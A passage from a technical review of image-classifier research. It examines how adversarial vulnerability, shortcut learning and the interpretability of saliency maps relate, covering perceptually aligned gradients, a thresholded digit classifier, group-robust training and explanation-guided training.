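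The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on how many features a network uses. Shah and colleagues' networks were easy to fool because they relied on one simple feature and ignored the others, while superposition requires a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. Both could be true of the same network if its hidden layers hold many features and its final layer uses only a few, as in the networks that Tsoy and Konstantinov studied. Shah and colleagues tested which features affected the answer, so their results don't show how many others the hidden layers contained.

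## What explanations of standard and robust networks show

Saliency maps relate a network's answer directly to its input, so researchers can use them without first finding the network's features. For ordinary networks, these maps often look like noise. If the noise comes from the cues that attackers exploit, that would support the claim that the same features make a network both easy to fool and hard to interpret.

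### How a gradient becomes a saliency map

Let $f_c(x)$ be the score of the class $c$ that the network predicts. The simplest saliency map sets the brightness of pixel $j$ to

$$s_j = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_j}\right| .$$

Backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, can also produce these values for all pixels at once. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot.

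A saliency map measures sensitivity, which can differ from importance. In the weak-cue task of Tsipras and colleagues, the ideal classifier's log-odds are $2.9x_1 + 0.06(x_2 + \dots + x_{10{,}001})$. A saliency map would show the strong feature about 50 times as bright as any weak one. But the weak features together usually outweigh it, so someone reading the map would misidentify the main cue. For the linear model with 900 unused inputs, the map would show the random starting weights of those inputs, although the inputs carry no information about the class.

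There are two main interpretations of a noisy map. Ilyas and colleagues' view is that it faithfully shows non-robust features, which look like noise because people can't recognise them. The other is that the map is a poor guide to what the network uses. Satkiewicz and colleagues improved a network's explanations without changing its decisions, which supports the second interpretation.

Mouton and colleagues take the first view. They compared saliency maps for a CT slice of a right kidney before and after an adversarial perturbation. The robust network's map stayed stable and concentrated on relevant anatomy, while the ordinary network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly. This is one illustrative case, and the comparison is uneven because each map shows the gradient for the predicted class, and the attack changed only the ordinary network's prediction. That network's two maps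 are therefore for different classes and would probably differ even if the saliency method were perfect.

### Whether the bright pixels matter

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether brighter pixels are more useful for classification. All three had also worked on the simplicity-bias experiments with slab features. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size, kept only the top $k$ per cent, and set the rest to zero. They then trained a new network on these images and measured its test accuracy. After doing the same with the bottom $k$ per cent, they calculated

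$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top } k} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom } k} .$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the dimmest pixels are more useful than the brightest. The original network might fail on partly blanked images simply because it wasn't trained on any, so the test trains a new one.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
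|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, house numbers | positive | larger and positive |
| Fully connected, clothing images | about the same as random for most $k$ | positive |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | negative for $k$ below 40% | mostly positive |
| ResNet-18, ten broad ImageNet classes | negative for $k$ below 40% | mostly positive |

On images of house numbers with 10% of pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the ordinary ones. Training against larger perturbations increased the scores on all four datasets.

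The negative scores are evidence against a simple version of the first reading. If the brightest pixels contained strongly predictive patterns, a new network should have learned more from them than from the dimmest ones. But a non-robust feature may be spread over many pixels, and blanking most of the image would destroy it. A large gradient can also mark a fragile cue that is no more informative than others. In the earlier example with two normally distributed classes, two equally informative features had weights of 1 and 10. This mismatch between gradient size and informativeness could explain a ranking that is no better than random, but not one that is worse.

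The test may also be biased toward robust networks. If their brightest pixels trace an object's outline, the positions of the remaining pixels reveal its shape, whatever their values. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that the new network may not learn the same features as the original. They therefore turned to data whose relevant features they knew in advance.

### Maps that show where evidence could have been

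Each BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in either position. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

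Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. A digit can appear in either block, so adding digit-like strokes to the square pattern would change an ordinary network's score. The gradient therefore highlights places where digits appear in other images. When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, as this explanation predicts.

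They also studied a simpler version with ten numbers per example. One of the first five is the signal, $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, and the other nine numbers are zero. An ordinary network with one wide hidden layer gave equal gradients to all five possible signal positions. The same architecture, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in each number, gave a large gradient only to the signal's actual position. For infinitely wide networks, they prove that some max-margin classifier has the same pattern as the ordinary network, with equal gradients at all possible signal positions and none elsewhere. Other max-margin classifiers may have different gradients.

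Two hand-built classifiers show why robustness and a clear gradient map can go together. One adds up the first five input numbers. Its gradient is the same at all five positions, and an attacker can flip its answer by changing each number by slightly more than 0.2. The other counts only the part of each number beyond 0.5 in magnitude. The four inactive positions therefore contribute nothing to the score or the gradient, and an attacker must change numbers by more than 0.5 to flip the answer. Frei and colleagues' robust network uses thresholds in the same way.

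The confusing map and the adversarial weakness have a common cause here, but it is not a shortcut, because all five positions are legitimate evidence of the class. The network in this example is opaque only in the sense that its explanations are noisy, since its features are easy to understand.

### Pictures drawn by robust networks

Tsipras and colleagues first noticed that robust networks have clearer gradients. They plotted the gradient of the loss for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a restricted set of ImageNet classes, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks had no pattern a person could recognise.

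They then ran PGD with a much larger perturbation budget than in training. The attacked image often looked like an example of another class when the network was robust, but like a noisy copy of the original when the network was ordinary. Blending the original with the robust network's attacked image produced a plausible transition between the two classes. Researchers call gradients that produce such recognizable changes perceptually aligned.

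Santurkar and co-authors used the effect to generate images in 2019. They started from a blurry random image drawn from a simple statistical model of a class, then repeatedly changed its pixels to raise a robust classifier's score for that class. The results resembled the class, although the network had only learned to classify. Engstrom and co-authors reported the same year that visualisations of a robust network's internal features were also much easier for people to describe.

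The generated images and visualisations are relevant to whether a network's features match human concepts, and the gradient plots to whether explanations look like noise. None of them shows whether a single neuron responds to several concepts. Gorton and Lewis's autoencoder results address that question more directly.

Most of this evidence depends on researchers looking at selected pictures. Tsipras and colleagues call their gradient experiments exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* notes that claims about human alignment are based mostly on visualisations. Testing those claims properly would require human subjects and an exact definition of alignment.

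A recognisable picture can also contain a shortcut. If a network relies on grass to identify cows, changing an image to raise its cow score may add grass. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often rely more on backgrounds than standard networks do, so their gradients could be easier to read even when their decisions depend more on a shortcut.

### Whether other kinds of robustness have the same effect

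Perceptual alignment might have been a side effect of training on attacked images. To find out, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomized smoothing, which makes a network robust by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\left[f(x+\epsilon)\right].$$

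They used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet pictures, without adversarial training. They couldn't calculate the average exactly, so they estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. They then changed each image towards a target class, by a Euclidean distance of up to 40. For a typical 224-by-224 image, that limit is equivalent to changing every colour value by about a tenth of its full range.

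The changed images looked like the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network. Images generated from random starting points also resembled their classes but often lacked overall coherence. One solar dish image, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. With more smoothing noise, the method tended to produce one complete object, and with less it scattered parts of the object across the image.

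These results suggest that perceptual alignment is not specific to adversarial training. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) extends the finding to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. It found that ordinary training produced neither robustness nor aligned gradients. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a theoretical reason for the smoothing result, deriving a gradient-alignment term from the effect of added noise on the training loss.

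Smoothing also makes it harder to distinguish a clearer network from a clearer explanation. SmoothGrad, a popular explanation method, averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of an image. The result is the gradient of a smoothed classifier, which averages the network's predictions over the same kind of noisy copies. The averaged map is therefore faithful to the smoothed classifier but may be misleading about the original network.

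### Whether aligned gradients bring robustness

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. For each training image and each class $t$, they chose a target direction $g(x,t)$ and minimised

$$L_{\text{class}}(x,y)+\lambda\sum_t\left[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\right].$$

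The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the second penalises a gradient that points in a different direction from its target. The simplest targets pointed from the training image towards an example of class $t$. The example could be one arbitrary photograph used for the whole class, the class average, or the most similar image in a sample from the class.

A more principled target came from a diffusion model. Such a model estimates how to change an image to make it more probable, either in general or as a member of a given class. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the first direction from the second leaves the direction that makes the class itself more probable:

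$$\nabla_x\log p(t\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid t)-\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacks are a strong standard set with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

| Training | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: attacked | Vision transformer: clean | Vision transformer: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 78.1% | 15.5% |
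| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 79.0% | 13.7% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial training (Euclidean) | 86.8% | 60.8% | 72.8% | 43.0% |

Aligning the gradients made both networks far more robust, and the diffusion targets worked best. The method was less effective against attacks that changed every pixel by up to 8/255. Under these attacks, the ResNet trained with diffusion targets scored 24.0%, compared with 37.6% for adversarial training against that type of attack. On a dataset with only 5,000 training images, training with diffusion targets beat adversarial training on both clean and attacked images.

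The experiment is good evidence that changing a network's gradients can make it robust, but weaker evidence that resemblance to human perception is the reason. Pointing every "cat" gradient towards the same cat photograph hardly captures what makes an image look like a cat, yet it raised the ResNet's accuracy under attack from zero to 46.6%. Training gradients towards equally smooth but meaningless patterns would help separate the two effects. For the vision transformer, however, the simple targets helped much less than the diffusion targets, so the content of the target also seems to matter. The diffusion targets also raised that network's clean accuracy by five points, which suggests they improved its training more generally.

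When Ganz and colleagues increased $\lambda$, the networks became more robust and their gradients, judged by eye, became more aligned. Satkiewicz's network was interpretable but not robust, so this result may not extend to every kind of interpretability.

### Sensitivity off the surface of natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose an explanation that covers both directions. Like the dimpled manifold model, it assumes that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface. The explanation splits a network's gradient into a part along this surface, $\nabla^{\text{on}}f$, and a part at right angles to it, $\nabla^{\text{off}}f$.

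For small random noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the average squared change in the output is about $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. The part of the noise that points off the surface, $u_{\text{off}}$, causes an average squared change of about $\sigma^2\|\nabla^{\text{off}}f\|^2$. Therefore, as the noise becomes very small,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

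The left side measures how much of the network's sensitivity comes from changes off the surface, and the right side measures how much of its gradient points off it. Making a network relatively insensitive to such changes is therefore the same as making its gradient lie along the surface.

In the linear model with 900 unused inputs, the weights on those inputs have a total length of 3. If the weights on the other inputs have a length of 1, leftover random weights make up $9/(9+1)$, or 90%, of the gradient's squared length. Removing them would clean up the map and make the model more robust without changing its answer to any natural input.

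Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, yet it mainly affects directions off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this is because a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, so the classification loss counteracts any reduction there but not elsewhere. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

They tested the idea on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to estimate the surface. As they strengthened three methods of robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply with it. At an intermediate level of robustness, the gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model. Too much robustness reduced accuracy and this resemblance,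 much as Jacobsen and colleagues' argument about excessive invariance would predict.

Srinivas and colleagues measured resemblance using the activations of another image network, AlexNet, rather than by asking people. Earlier research found that this measure matches human judgements of similarity well, but it may match them less well for gradients, which are unusual images. The diffusion model's gradients were also only a substitute for those of an ideal classifier, which the researchers could not calculate.

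This explanation weakens the case that shortcuts cause noisy maps, since the leftover sensitivity is not a shortcut. But the relabelling experiments suggest that this sensitivity is not the only source of noise.

Perceptual alignment doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier highlights only the "signal" in an image. They define the signal as the smallest part of the image for which the rest is statistically independent of the label. If cows usually stand on grass in the data, grass can be part of the signal, and an ideal classifier for those data could have a clear, faithful saliency map that highlights the grass.

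### Finding shortcuts with explanations

A clear map can help developers find a shortcut if they recognise what the map highlights. For example, in 2019 Lapuschkin and co-authors clustered a classifier's explanations for many images and found that it was using a source tag on the photographs as a cue for "horse". Clustering helps because a person may dismiss an odd highlight in one map but notice it when it recurs across many. A tag is also easy to recognise as a shortcut because it is visible and plainly not part of a horse.

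Other shortcuts are harder to find. Adebayo and co-authors reported in 2022 that explanation methods often miss a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. Shah and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which people failed to identify defective models from saliency maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions. They also cite a randomised trial in which explanations did not make people more accurate at a classification task.

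Explanation maps that look clearer are not always more faithful. In tests that Shah and colleagues describe, researchers randomised a network's weights or its training labels, which should change any explanation that depends on what the network learned. Plain gradients passed these tests, but several methods that produce sharper pictures failed, including guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network. A developer who chooses a method because its maps look clear may therefore see a convincing picture of an object even when the network uses something else.

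A recent method tests one suspected factor at a time. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, starts with two versions of an input that differ in a single factor, such as the background. The method reveals both gradually from the same uninformative starting image and records the difference in the network's score at each stage, $r(t)$. The final difference $r(1)$ determines how to classify the earlier ones:

- If the final difference is large enough to matter, earlier differences with the same sign count as evidence and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction.
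- If the final difference is negligible, all the earlier differences count as fragility.

The three amounts add up to the total response, which is what many perturbation methods report. In one test, networks learned to classify object shapes in scenes where wall colour was correlated with the label. Across 52 training checkpoints, the gap between the evidence for wall colour and the evidence for shape had a correlation of 0.94 with the accuracy a network lost when the link between colour and label was reversed. The test measured shortcut reliance separately from the explanation, so it is fairly strong evidence that the method can detect a planted shortcut.

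In a second test, with 72 models and ImageNet-9 backgrounds, the largest of the three amounts matched the network's observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the total response alone. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the cases had nearly identical total responses, so no method using only the total could have done much better than guessing among three possibilities.

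Changing only how the images were revealed gave a more useful result for judging saliency methods. The total response rose by nearly 80%, but evidence barely changed and fragility more than quadrupled, so the increase came from the explanation procedure rather than the networks. Some of what looks like a strong reaction to a feature may therefore be a reaction to partly hidden images, which the network does not normally encounter.

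In the wall-colour and background tests, the researcher chose which factor to change. The method can also generate comparisons by removing or replacing parts of an image, but a large response to one part does not show whether that part belongs to the meaning of the label. Someone still has to recognise that wall colour is irrelevant to shape. If the network relies on a faint pattern that people can't name, even an accurate measurement of that reliance would not show whether the pattern is part of the label's meaning.

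## Networks trained or built to avoid shortcuts

If shortcuts make networks vulnerable to attack and hard to interpret, removing them should reduce both problems. To test this fully, researchers would need to remove a network's reliance on a shortcut, then measure its accuracy under attack and how easy it is to interpret. They have built and trained many networks to avoid shortcuts, but have rarely measured all of these outcomes on the same network.

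### A digit classifier made of readable parts

Satkiewicz tried to prevent shortcuts through the design of the network itself. His network tells handwritten 3s from 5s and has about 5,000 parameters. Its basic component, which he calls a semantic feature, is a pattern $f$ together with a set of small changes $L_p$ that preserve its meaning. To find a shape in an image $x$, the network tries every changed version of the pattern and keeps the best match:

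$$\text{match}(x) = \max_{p}\left\langle x, \frac{L_p f}{\|L_p f\|}\right\rangle .$$

A slightly tilted stroke therefore still counts as the same stroke. The designer chooses which kinds of change to allow, and training learns the pattern. The network has four layers:

1. **Pixel thresholding.** This layer pushes each brightness value, from 0 for black to 1 for white, towards "off", "undecided" or "on". Training put the two boundaries at about 0.37 and 0.56.
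2. **Rotated filters.** Two 5-by-5 filters, each tried at 32 angles, measure whether a pixel lies on a bright line.
3. **Shapes.** Eight 20-by-20 patterns detect particular strokes in particular places. Each has 32 learned versions that are slightly shifted, rotated or stretched. Nearly all the parameters are in this layer.
4. **Logical readout.** This layer combines the eight shape matches into a score for each digit.

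Four of the shapes belong to the digit 3 and four to the digit 5. If $a_1,\dots,a_4$ are the matches for the first group and $a_5,\dots,a_8$ those for the second, the trained network's score for a 3 is

$$1.07\max(a_1,\dots,a_4) - 0.78a_5 - 0.71a_6 - 0.80a_7 - 0.81a_8 .$$

The network classifies an image as a 3 if it contains at least one of the shapes for a 3 and none of the shapes for a 5. Satkiewicz built this rule into the network before training, and training adjusted only the numerical values.

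The network classified 99.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and about 92% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Satkiewicz used no adversarial training, only random noise added to the training images. The learned shapes look like parts of digits, and a person can trace the network's mistakes. In one case, the network mistook the middle of a 3 for the top of a 5.

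A larger version for all ten digits, with 50 shapes and about 20,000 parameters, scored about 98% on clean images and 80% under AutoAttack. The two-digit result looks better partly because guessing between two digits is right 50% of the time. Satkiewicz cites about 94% on all ten digits as the state of the art for certified defences, which prove that no perturbation within the same budget can change the answer. His network is therefore less robust than the best defences for this task, though it is easier to interpret.

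No independent test of the network seems to have been published, and one would be useful because of its thresholding layer. Thresholding makes the network's output almost flat around most inputs, so attacks that follow gradients can fail and make the network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack reduces this risk because it includes a gradient-free attack. Satkiewicz also ran another gradient-free attack on sample images and found that the smallest changes that fooled the network often made the digit ambiguous to people too.

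### What made the network robust

Satkiewicz also removed or simplified parts of the network to see how much each one mattered. The table shows approximate accuracy under attack, inferred from the gains and losses he reported.

| Network for 3s and 5s | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Complete network | 92% |
| Two shapes instead of eight | 90% |
| No rotated filters | 86% |
| No noise during training | 30% |
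| No thresholding or rotated filters | 0% |

The shape layer does the most to make the network readable, but it offered no protection when applied directly to the pixels. Each match is a weighted sum of pixel values, so changing every pixel by up to 0.3 can shift it by as much as

$$0.3\sum_i |f_i| .$$

For a pattern of 400 pixels scaled to length 1, this sum can reach 20, so an attacker may be able to shift the match score by 6. An image with 100 white pixels on a black background can score at most 10. As in Tsipras and colleagues' weak-cue task, many small changes add up because they all move the score in the same direction.

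Thresholding blocks the attack because the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, which is slightly too little to cross the layer's boundaries. A black pixel can rise only to 0.3, which is still "off", and a white pixel can fall only to 0.7, which is still "on". Most pixels in these images are close to black or white, so the layer removes most of the attacker's changes. Training with noise also matters, apparently because it teaches the network where to put the boundaries and how to handle intermediate values. Neither thresholding nor noise was enough alone.

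This explanation has little to do with shortcuts. The shapes resemble parts of digits, so they are core features, yet a network that used them directly was completely vulnerable. Adding the thresholds made the network robust without replacing any misleading cue. Satkiewicz suggests that adversarial vulnerability may come mostly from fragile early layers, which differs from the claim in his abstract. He tested the network only on clean and attacked digits, so his results don't show whether it relies less on shortcuts than an ordinary network does.

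Thresholding and noise may well remove faint, non-robust patterns in pixel brightness, as a defender of the shortcut account could point out. But the attack on the shape layer shows that a network can be vulnerable without an unreadable pattern.

Part of the measured robustness may also be excessive invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues found that changes of up to 0.3 per pixel sometimes make people see a different digit, but a standard robustness test would still count the original digit as the correct answer. In one of Satkiewicz's examples, the first two layers erased the thin top of a 3, leaving an ambiguous digit.

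Photographs have no such thresholds, because every level of brightness can carry information and colour matters too. Satkiewicz calls his early results on CIFAR-10 promising but says they show the need for careful engineering. Adversarially trained networks still make many errors under attack, even with the smaller perturbation budget usual for CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 46% accuracy under attack in 2017, and the one that Crawford and colleagues attacked in 2026 kept 61.6%. The networks and attacks differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of progress.

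### Clearer explanations without more robustness

Satkiewicz's later work with Corizzo and Pietroń shows that a network's explanations can also be improved without making it less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In an ordinary convolutional network, each ReLU either passes a signal or blocks it, and the gradient is passed or blocked at the same units on the way back. Satkiewicz and colleagues replace this on-off switching with a gradual weighting in the backward calculation, so a unit that was almost active can still contribute to the explanation.

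They also used the softened calculation to change images towards a chosen class. Ten steps towards "ostrich" added recognisable necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich. With ordinary gradients, the same procedure mostly produced noise. Other researchers had obtained similar pictures from robust networks, but the softened calculation produced them from standard networks.

The networks' decisions don't change, so the networks rely on the same cues and are exactly as easy to fool as before. The new explanations did better in 33 of 40 comparisons on two convolutional networks, but in only 13 of 20 on a transformer.

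### Group-robust training and last-layer retraining

Most methods for removing shortcuts target one that the developer already knows about. They divide the training data into groups by label and shortcut, such as land birds on land and land birds on water. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can leave a high error rate in a small group. In the hair-colour task described earlier, an ordinary network misclassified about 60% of blond men. They made up 0.85% of the training images, so errors at that rate would add only about half a percentage point to the average error.

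Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right].$$

The loss then depends only on the blond men for as long as they are the group with the highest loss, however few they are. A network can no longer reach a low loss by using a shortcut that fails for one group. However, if the group is very small, the network may memorise its examples.

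Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and co-authors introduced in 2022, takes less computation. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces only its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which the groups are balanced. This can work only if the earlier layers have already learned the core features. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that most of the damage they classed as forgetting occurred in the final layer, which suggests that the earlier layers have often learned those features.

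Last-layer retraining also tests the link between shortcuts and opacity, because it can greatly reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut without changing how any hidden neuron responds to images. Neurons that responded to several unrelated concepts still do. Retraining can make individual decisions easier to explain, because they now depend on different features, but it can't make the features themselves easier to interpret. Its effect on adversarial vulnerability is harder to predict, because the new final layer may give more or less weight to non-robust features.

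In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations. They deliberately made the conditions difficult, with little data, a very strong shortcut and few counterexamples even in the validation set. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images to change the network's answer and adds them to the training set.

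Most of the methods in the comparison require a group label for each image, and labelling images by hand is often infeasible. Delzer and Bender therefore tried to find the groups automatically by clustering the network's explanations, but this had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. They also found it hard to choose good settings for any of the methods because there were so few counterexamples for validation.

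The study's goal was to improve generalisation to underrepresented groups, so it mainly tests whether developers can reduce a network's reliance on a known shortcut. Success at this is little evidence that the network can resist adversarial attacks, because it can stop using the background of a bird photograph and still rely on faint patterns in the bird's feathers.

### Training guided by explanations

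Developers can also mark which parts of each training image are irrelevant. Ross and co-authors proposed a penalty in 2017 that discourages a network from responding to them. If the mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, training minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\left\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\right\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also added a penalty on large weights.

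Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, point out that a small gradient at one image doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the masked pixels. For example, suppose that the output depends on the shade $s$ of a patch as $s^2$, and that $s=0$ in the training image. The gradient there is zero, so the penalty is too, but changing the shade to 1 still changes the output by 1. They therefore penalise the largest gradient that any allowed change to the masked pixels can produce:

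$$\max_{\|\xi\|<\varepsilon}\left\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\right\|_2 .$$

In the example, if the shade can vary between $-1$ and 1, the largest gradient has size 2, so the network's use of the patch is no longer hidden. Finding the exact maximum is impractical in a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random changes, searching with an attack similar to PGD, or calculating a guaranteed upper bound.

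The methods were tested on handwritten digits with a grey patch whose shade indicates the label during training, and on photographs of skin lesions, where a bandage can act as a shortcut.

| Training method | Digits: average | Digits: worst group | Skin lesions: average | Skin lesions: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 22.4% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Penalty at the training image only | 92.2% | 85.4% | 72.5% | 63.0% |
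| Random changes | 93.3% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| Attack search | 93.5% | 89.5% | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Guaranteed bound | 97.0% | 94.7% | 85.4% | 71.5% |

All the penalties improved accuracy on the worst group, and the new ones improved it more than the original did. The ranking of the new methods on skin lesions is uncertain because their worst-group accuracy varied a lot between runs. Developers also don't need to make a mask for every image, since on the digits the version with the guaranteed bound kept its advantage when only a fraction of the training images had masks.

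This method has an unusually direct link to adversarial robustness. If the gradient for the masked pixels never exceeds $\delta$, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in those pixels can change the output by at most $\delta\varepsilon$. Training therefore protects the network against attacks on the masked region, but it offers no such guarantee for the digit or the skin lesion itself.

Ghitu and colleagues' measurements hint that some protection may extend beyond the masked region. On the digits, a bound on how much the gradient could vary in that region fell from about 500 to 0.9. The figures they report imply that the corresponding bound for the rest of the image fell from about 330 to 39, although the penalty didn't target it. But these bounds describe the stability of gradients. The study mainly measured accuracy across groups and the network's sensitivity to different regions, not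 accuracy under attacks on the whole image. Running those attacks would be a simple way to test whether removing a visible shortcut also reduces adversarial vulnerability.

### Whether better-looking explanations mean better reasons

Guided training can also go wrong if the network learns to produce acceptable explanations without changing how it decides. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested for this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), using pictures of clothing pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. It predicted the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and was random in the main test.

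One study compared two families of methods for avoiding shortcuts. The first changes the training data, for example by also showing the network each clothing item without its background, and the second penalises saliency outside the item or rewards saliency that matches its outline. The best method of the first kind raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while methods of the second kind raised it by at most 1.6 points. However, the second kind improved the appearance of the explanations more, increasing the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 points on average.

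Showing the network only the clothing item worked best when the shortcut was in a separate part of the picture. In that case, it also shifted the network's reliance from the shortcut to the clothing. It worked less well for the colour tint, because the cut-out item keeps the tint. The accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated, since Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same test images.

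Dembinsky and colleagues found modest results for saliency penalties, while Ghitu and colleagues found large gains. The difference is not surprising, because Dembinsky and colleagues averaged over different shortcuts and strengths, including cases where the ordinary network relied so little on the shortcut that there was little to correct. They also penalised ordinary gradients at the training images, the weakness that Ghitu and colleagues set out to fix.

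Dembinsky and colleagues also measured fidelity, or how well an explanation identifies the pixels that affect the network's answer. They checked whether changing the pixels an explanation ranked most important altered the output sooner than changing less important ones. With the strongest background shortcut, training on items alone improved accuracy and reduced shortcut reliance, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. With the strongest corner-square shortcut, combining all the methods for avoiding shortcuts improved accuracy, reduced shortcut reliance and made the explanations look better, but fidelity fell again.

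The second result probably occurred because the ordinary network was easy to explain. It relied on the coloured square, and its explanations pointed there. Guided training shifted the explanations to the clothing faster than it shifted the network's reliance. This is some of the clearest evidence against the claim that shortcuts make a network opaque, at least when the shortcut is a visible patch and readability means that a saliency map identifies the cue in use. It may not apply to shortcuts that people can't recognise.

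### Encouraging a network to use more evidence

Another approach is to make the network learn cues it neglects. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* gives the example of a swan, which a person can recognise by its head, neck or wings. A network that relies on the head alone may fail when the head is hidden.

The method divides a training image into regions and finds those whose removal moves the network's prediction towards a rival class. It covers some of these regions with a blurred or averaged version of the image and adds the result to the training data with its original label, so the network must learn from what remains. Unlike the masks that Ghitu and colleagues use, the method doesn't need a person to identify irrelevant regions, but it may cover a core feature as readily as a shortcut.

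With CLIP, a model trained on images and text, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, about four points on noisy images, and 18.0 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes. These results suggest that the network had learned too few cues, as one would expect from the experiments on simplicity bias.

Using more cues could make a network more or less vulnerable to attacks. It would have protected the networks trained on Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, but it makes a network vulnerable in Tsipras and colleagues' task. So whether this kind of training makes a network more robust should depend on how far an attacker can change each additional cue, which better accuracy on noisy images doesn't show.

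### A proposed common remedy

In *Be Persistent* (2024), Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie argue that shortcut learning underlies bias, failures on new kinds of data and adversarial examples, and they use this shared cause as the starting point for a single solution. They also argue that shortcut learning can be detected in how a network's neurons work together.

To look for that trace, they run many inputs through a network and record every neuron's activation. The distance between two neurons is 1 minus the correlation between their activations, so neurons that are active together are close. They then connect all pairs whose distance is below a threshold and gradually raise the threshold. Loops of connected neurons appear and later fill in as more connections form. This technique, called persistent homology, measures each loop's persistence, which is the range of thresholds over which it survives.

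Suppose four neurons form a ring, with a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours and 0.5 between opposite neurons. The loop appears at a threshold of 0.3, when neighbours connect, and fills in at 0.5, when opposite neurons connect, so its persistence is 0.2. Dolatabadi and colleagues interpret highly persistent loops as signs of an unusually direct path from input to answer.

One test compared 70 networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with 70 trained on each of six versions altered by availability attacks. The average persistence differed clearly between the clean networks and each of the other groups. Another test used ten tasks on celebrity photographs to compare ordinary networks with networks trained to reduce gender bias. On hair colour, the less biased networks had a worst-group accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 54.8% for the ordinary ones. The average persistence of their five strongest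 loops was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for the ordinary networks.

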